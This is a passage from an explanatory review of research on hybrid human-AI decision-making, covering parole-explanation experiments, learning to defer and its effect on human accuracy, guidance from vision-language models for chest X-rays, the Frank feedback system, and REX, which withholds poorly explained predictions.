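| Difference in accuracy between races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Difference in accuracy between sexes | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score (0–100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The explanations did not improve overall accuracy, and the experimental condition accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy. Agreement with the AI fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the explanations reduced people's reliance on the AI. With or without the chart, people agreed with the AI more often than the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored its advice, so the advice had some influence. The chart also made the tool significantly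 harder to use.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer, because seven of their ten measures of unequal treatment fell significantly across the conditions. But the conditions also differed in the number of decisions, which could explain the fall. Each participant's score was the size of the difference between two groups, whichever group it favoured, and such differences tend to be larger by chance when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average difference in accuracy of about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The observed differences were no larger than these. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, but the differences expected by chance fall in the same pattern as their results.

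The largest reported benefit is the rise in correct denials from 45.3% to 62.8%, with the condition accounting for 21% of the variation. This result is hard to interpret because an average of 45.3% fits poorly with 60.2% accuracy. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who denied parole at least once and was right in more than half of all decisions must also have been right in more than half of their denials. The mismatch may come from how participants who denied parole to none of the eight candidates were scored.

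Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions in each condition could show whether any gain in fairness is real. To test for synergy as well, the experiment would need an AI whose advice was right more often than chance, and explanations that described the AI's actual biases.

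## Dividing decisions and learning from human feedback

Even a loan officer who can question a classifier needs a rule for who decides each application. In their survey *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2026), Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. Under human oversight, the classifier produces a decision for every application, which the officer accepts or rejects. In learning to abstain, an algorithm assigns each application to either the classifier or the officer to decide alone. In learning together, the officer sees the reasons for the classifier's output and corrects them, and the classifier trains on the corrections.

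Oversight requires the officer to look at every application and find the classifier's mistakes herself. Abstention is meant to save her time by sending her only the cases where she is likely to help.

### Who decides which case

Learning to reject, the simplest form of abstention, hands a person the cases where the classifier is least confident. Learning to defer also takes the person's abilities into account. Suppose the classifier has a 55% chance of being right about a baker's application and the officer has a 50% chance. On a farmer's application, the classifier has a 70% chance and the officer has a 95% chance. If the officer has time for only one, learning to reject would send her the baker's, which she is less likely than the classifier to get right, but learning to defer would send her the farmer's.

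For each case x, a deferral rule ρ takes the value 0 if the machine keeps the case and 1 if it passes the case on. Training tries to minimise the total of this loss over all cases:

loss = 1[ρ(x) = 0] × M(x) + 1[ρ(x) = 1] × H(x)

M(x) is the machine's loss on the case and H(x) is the human's. Each bracketed term equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, so only the loss of whoever decides the case counts. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This error count is hard to optimise directly, so most methods minimise a smoother formula that approximates it.

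In a hypothetical example, a classifier would get 85 of 100 applications right on its own. It defers 20 to an officer, of which it would have got only 10 right, and gets 75 of the remaining 80 right. Its coverage, the share of cases it decides without her, is 80%. If the officer gets 15 of the 20 right, the team scores 90 and the total loss is 10 errors, five from each. This is synergy if she would score 80 alone, because the team does better than either would separately. If she gets only 10 of the 20 right, the team scores 85, the same as the classifier alone.

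Punzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which deferral achieved synergy. They also note that the method needs a person's answers on the training cases, ideally from whoever will later receive the deferred cases. Training can change the classifier and the deferral rule, but it treats those answers as fixed. It therefore assumes that the officer will be as accurate on 20 deferred applications in a row as she was when they were scattered among 80 others.

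### How deferral can change the person's accuracy

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Too Much of the Same*, a paper funded by TANGO. They first examined which cases three deferral methods pass to humans. One method defers when the classifier's confidence is low, another compares that confidence with a model of human error, and the third trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. All three deferred a disproportionate share of cases from whichever class was rare in training.

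In one set of chest X-rays, the rare class made up 3.2% of the training images. With coverage set at 90%, the methods should defer about 10% of all images to a person, but they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. When the researchers made one type of galaxy rare in a galaxy classifier's training data, that type's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the methods, and to 67% under the method that models human error. A classifier that has seen few examples of a class may well need help with it, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but the person then receives a very uneven set of cases.

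For the second part of the study, the researchers recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the experiment's browser tab. Each participant classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, after reading that an AI model had passed these images on. One group saw equal numbers of each type, another saw 90% smooth images, and the third saw 90% non-smooth images. Participants did not find out during the task whether their answers were right.

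People did worse on whichever type of galaxy was more common in their set. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 62% when they were the majority, 72% in balanced sets and 79% when they were rare, although the gap between 72% and 79% was not statistically significant. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also rose as they became rarer, and all three differences were significant.

In the main statistical model, the set's composition had no significant effect by itself (p = .735) but interacted strongly with galaxy type (p < .001). This model weights the two types equally, so lower accuracy on the common type and higher accuracy on the rare type cancel out. But nine in ten images in an uneven set are of the common type, so average accuracy across all images was lower in the uneven sets (65% and 66%) than in balanced ones (75%). Composition did have an effect in another model that ignored galaxy type (p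 = .007).

This is the reverse of airport screening, where people tend to miss rare dangerous objects. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the cause is a "test-taker's effect", as when a student doubts a correct answer because the last four answers were also C. In an exploratory analysis, they found that when participants switched from one answer to the other, they were more often wrong after a long run of identical answers in the uneven sets, but not in the balanced ones.

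That pattern could arise without any such doubt. Long runs of identical answers are mostly of the common type, so the next change is usually to the rare type, and it is usually wrong because few images are of that type. Suppose someone is right about 75% of both types in a set that is 90% smooth. Changes after a single answer would be right 75% of the time, but changes after five identical answers would be right only about 30% of the time. The lower accuracy on the common type still fits with participants expecting a more even mix.

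Participants saw only deferred images, and the researchers did not combine their answers with the classifier's, so the study does not show whether the team's overall accuracy fell. In the loan example, a drop from 75% to 65% would reduce the officer's correct answers from 15 to 13 and the team's from 90 to 88, still more than the classifier would get alone. The researchers propose, but did not test, warning people that deferred cases may be uneven or building the change in human accuracy into the deferral method.

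### Guidance in place of a verdict

Another complaint about deferral is that it leaves people alone with the hardest cases. The officer gets no help with the 20 applications the classifier could not handle, and showing her its verdicts on them could anchor her to poor answers. In 2024, Banerjee, Teso, Sayin and Passerini proposed "learning to guide", in which the model gives the expert written guidance on each case and the expert always decides. Their first method trained a model to write guidance that helps people decide well. The drawback is that the officer must again decide all 100 applications.

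*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, ConfGuide, which needs no such training. A classifier first scores 14 possible findings on a chest X-ray. A statistical procedure then sets the minimum score for flagging a finding, so that the average share of real findings missed stays below a chosen limit. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, writes reasons for and against each flagged finding, and the doctor decides.

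The test set the limit on missed findings at 45%, which is a weak guarantee, and the flagged sets missed 43% of real findings on average. The doctor could not add back a finding that the classifier had left out. A much stricter limit reduced the misses to about 9%, but it flagged an average of 11 to 12 of the 14 findings per image, which would tell a doctor very little.

Two AI models judged the flagged findings on 500 X-rays in place of doctors, first from the image alone and then with the guidance too. The guidance raised one model's F1 score from 47.1% to 50.8% and the other's from 42.3% to 48.9%. The classifier had flagged eight of the nine collapsed lungs, but both simulated doctors dismissed all eight when they had the guidance. Real doctors might use the guidance better or worse than these models did.

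### Corrections to labels and reasons

When a person and a model learn together, the person also changes the model. For example, a loan officer corrects a particular label, such as "refuse", or a particular reason, such as the applicant's postcode. By contrast, in the preference training of chatbots, people say which of several answers they prefer, and the model learns to produce more like it.

One way to correct a reason is to create extra training data. If the officer marks the postcode as irrelevant, a program can copy the application many times with random postcodes and the same decision. A classifier trained on the copies is less likely to rely on the postcode. Other methods add a penalty to the training objective when the model relies on an input that the person has ruled out.

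Frank, a system partly funded by TANGO, learns from labels. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, set out a loop that would work as follows in a bank:

1. The officer decides an application, and a classifier independently predicts a decision.
2. If a rule from the officer's supervisor covers the application, the rule's decision stands, whatever she chose.
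3. Otherwise, the program looks for earlier applications that are the same in everything except, at most, a protected attribute such as sex. If they received a different decision, she must change either the new decision or the old ones.
4. If there are no such applications and the classifier disagrees with her, the program may query her decision. It can show her the classifier's rule or similar cases, but she can keep her decision.
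5. The classifier trains on the final decision.

The program also periodically compares how often different groups receive favourable decisions and suggests past decisions to reverse, though the officer can decline these suggestions.

In step 4, the program decides whether to query the officer based on the classifier's confidence in each answer and both of their track records. Suppose the classifier is 0.7 confident in refusing and 0.3 in approving, and the officer approves. In the past, 80% of the classifier's refusals became final, as did 90% of the officer's approvals. The score is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.29, which is above the 0.05 threshold used in the tests, so the program queries her. These track records only record which answers became final, not which were right. An officer who never backs down therefore builds up an excellent record while the classifier's gets worse, and the program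 becomes less likely to query her.

In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) propose that people also explain their own decisions directly to a model. The usual forms of human input they list include examples, labels, ratings and behaviour such as clicks. Less often, people edit a model's rules or explanations. Under the proposal, a doctor might say that a diagnosis must take age into account, or give a high white blood cell count a weight of 0.8 and fever 0.4. She might also name something she sees in the data that isn't a separate input, such as an irregular heart rhythm, or explain herself in ordinary text.

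They also imagine extending Frank's queries into a conversation. The program shows the officer a similar applicant she refused, and she replies that the current applicant has far more savings. The classifier then has to learn that savings matter in cases like these, but not necessarily in all cases. If her reason is that an applicant's employer is closing, the bank first has to add that information to its data.

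*Talking Back* reports no experiment and offers its suggestions for changing the learning algorithms as starting points. Experts may give conflicting reasons for the same decision, and Dix and colleagues suggest giving more weight to greater expertise or letting the model learn several valid ways of deciding. A harder problem is that experts may unknowingly make up their reasons. A model trained on those reasons would learn to decide in a way that the expert does not.

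### When the feedback is wrong

Mazzoni and colleagues tested Frank on three simulated users, one always right, one right 75% of the time, and one choosing at random. Each labelled 2,000 records from datasets on income, reoffending and promotion. The table gives the accuracy of the final decisions when the user declined every query in step 4, so any change in accuracy came from Frank's other checks.

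| Simulated user | User's own accuracy | Income | Reoffending | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 83% | 77% | 91% |
| Right 75% of the time | 75% | 77% | 64% | 83% |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 57% | 50% | 66% |

The checks helped some of the weaker users but made the perfect user worse on all three datasets. Part of the loss comes from the fairness checks, which reverse decisions to reduce differences between groups. Mazzoni and colleagues point out that the recorded outcomes may be biased, so agreement with them is not always desirable. The gains on promotion are less impressive than they look, because only 8% of those records were positive and refusing everyone would have scored 92%.

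Random mistakes did limited damage to the classifier. Without the extra checks, a classifier that learned from the user who was right 75% of the time scored 77% on new income records, compared with 83% for one that learned from the perfect user. On reoffending the scores were 65% and 69%, and on promotion both were 93%. Random errors partly cancel out because they have no consistent direction. But if an officer always undervalues self-employed applicants, the classifier learns to undervalue them too.

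A wrong rule does more harm when nobody can overrule it. In the reoffending test, one supervisor's rule gave the same label to everyone with a prior offence. When that rule was the only check switched on, the perfect user's accuracy fell from 100% to 65%. The researchers left the rule out of their main comparison.

Explanations could also spread the classifier's mistakes to the user. Mazzoni and colleagues simulated users who accepted a suggestion if they agreed with more than half of the examples the program showed. When predicting reoffending, one simulated user accepted 94% of suggestions, compared with about half when it chose at random. Accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, and the gap between the sexes in the user's decisions shrank. Whether people would react the same way is unknown.

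*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether the order of a model's mistakes affects the quality of people's feedback. Earlier research had found that people who see a system succeed at first may rely on it too much later. In the new experiments, participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no classifier, so the researchers could choose when the box would be wrong.

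In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 images. The model's box was right 60% of the time, but depending on the group, its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed constant. The quality of the feedback barely differed between groups, with participants' boxes covering an average of 75% or 76% of the correct area in each. When the model's box was wrong and the face was hard to find, people who had seen most of the errors early agreed with it slightly less, with an overlap of 19% compared with 24% in the other groups.

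In the second experiment, 354 people had two sessions of 40 images, with a supposed update to the model in between. The box had been right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session, but this did not significantly affect how much people agreed with it in the second. The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when they know a model has changed.

Whether the model's box was right made a bigger difference than order did. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 80% of the correct area when the model's box was right but 69% when it was wrong, which is when a correction matters most. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because confirming a correct box gives a perfect score while moving one by hand rarely does. No model learned from the corrections, so the experiments do not show how much the remaining inaccuracy would matter.

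### Withholding poor explanations

A system can also use people's judgments to learn when not to answer. A classifier may be confident and even right for a bad reason, and deferral based on confidence alone would miss such cases. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces REX, a program that passes a case to a person when the classifier's explanation is poor.

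REX learns from explanations that people have rated. It also automatically measures whether the inputs named in an explanation drive the prediction and whether repeated explanations of the same prediction agree. It uses all of this to calculate a quality score for each new explanation. If the score is below a threshold, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction. A higher threshold removes more poor explanations but leaves the person more cases to decide.

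On five datasets with simulated ratings, REX separated good from poor explanations better than every rival method. A harder test used 1,050 predictions of whether a football shot would score. Each explanation showed how factors such as the distance to goal had raised or lowered the predicted chance, and five people rated it. Given one good and one poor explanation, REX scored the good one higher 64% of the time, compared with 53% for the best rival, 50% for guessing and 46% for deferral based on the classifier's confidence.

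So even REX often got the order wrong, although the researchers had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed too much. Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that REX depends on good ratings and is not designed to make decisions more accurate. If loan officers give low ratings to explanations that are correct but unfamiliar, REX will learn to withhold them and the correct predictions they explain. The officers would then have to decide those applications themselves, without information that might have changed their minds.
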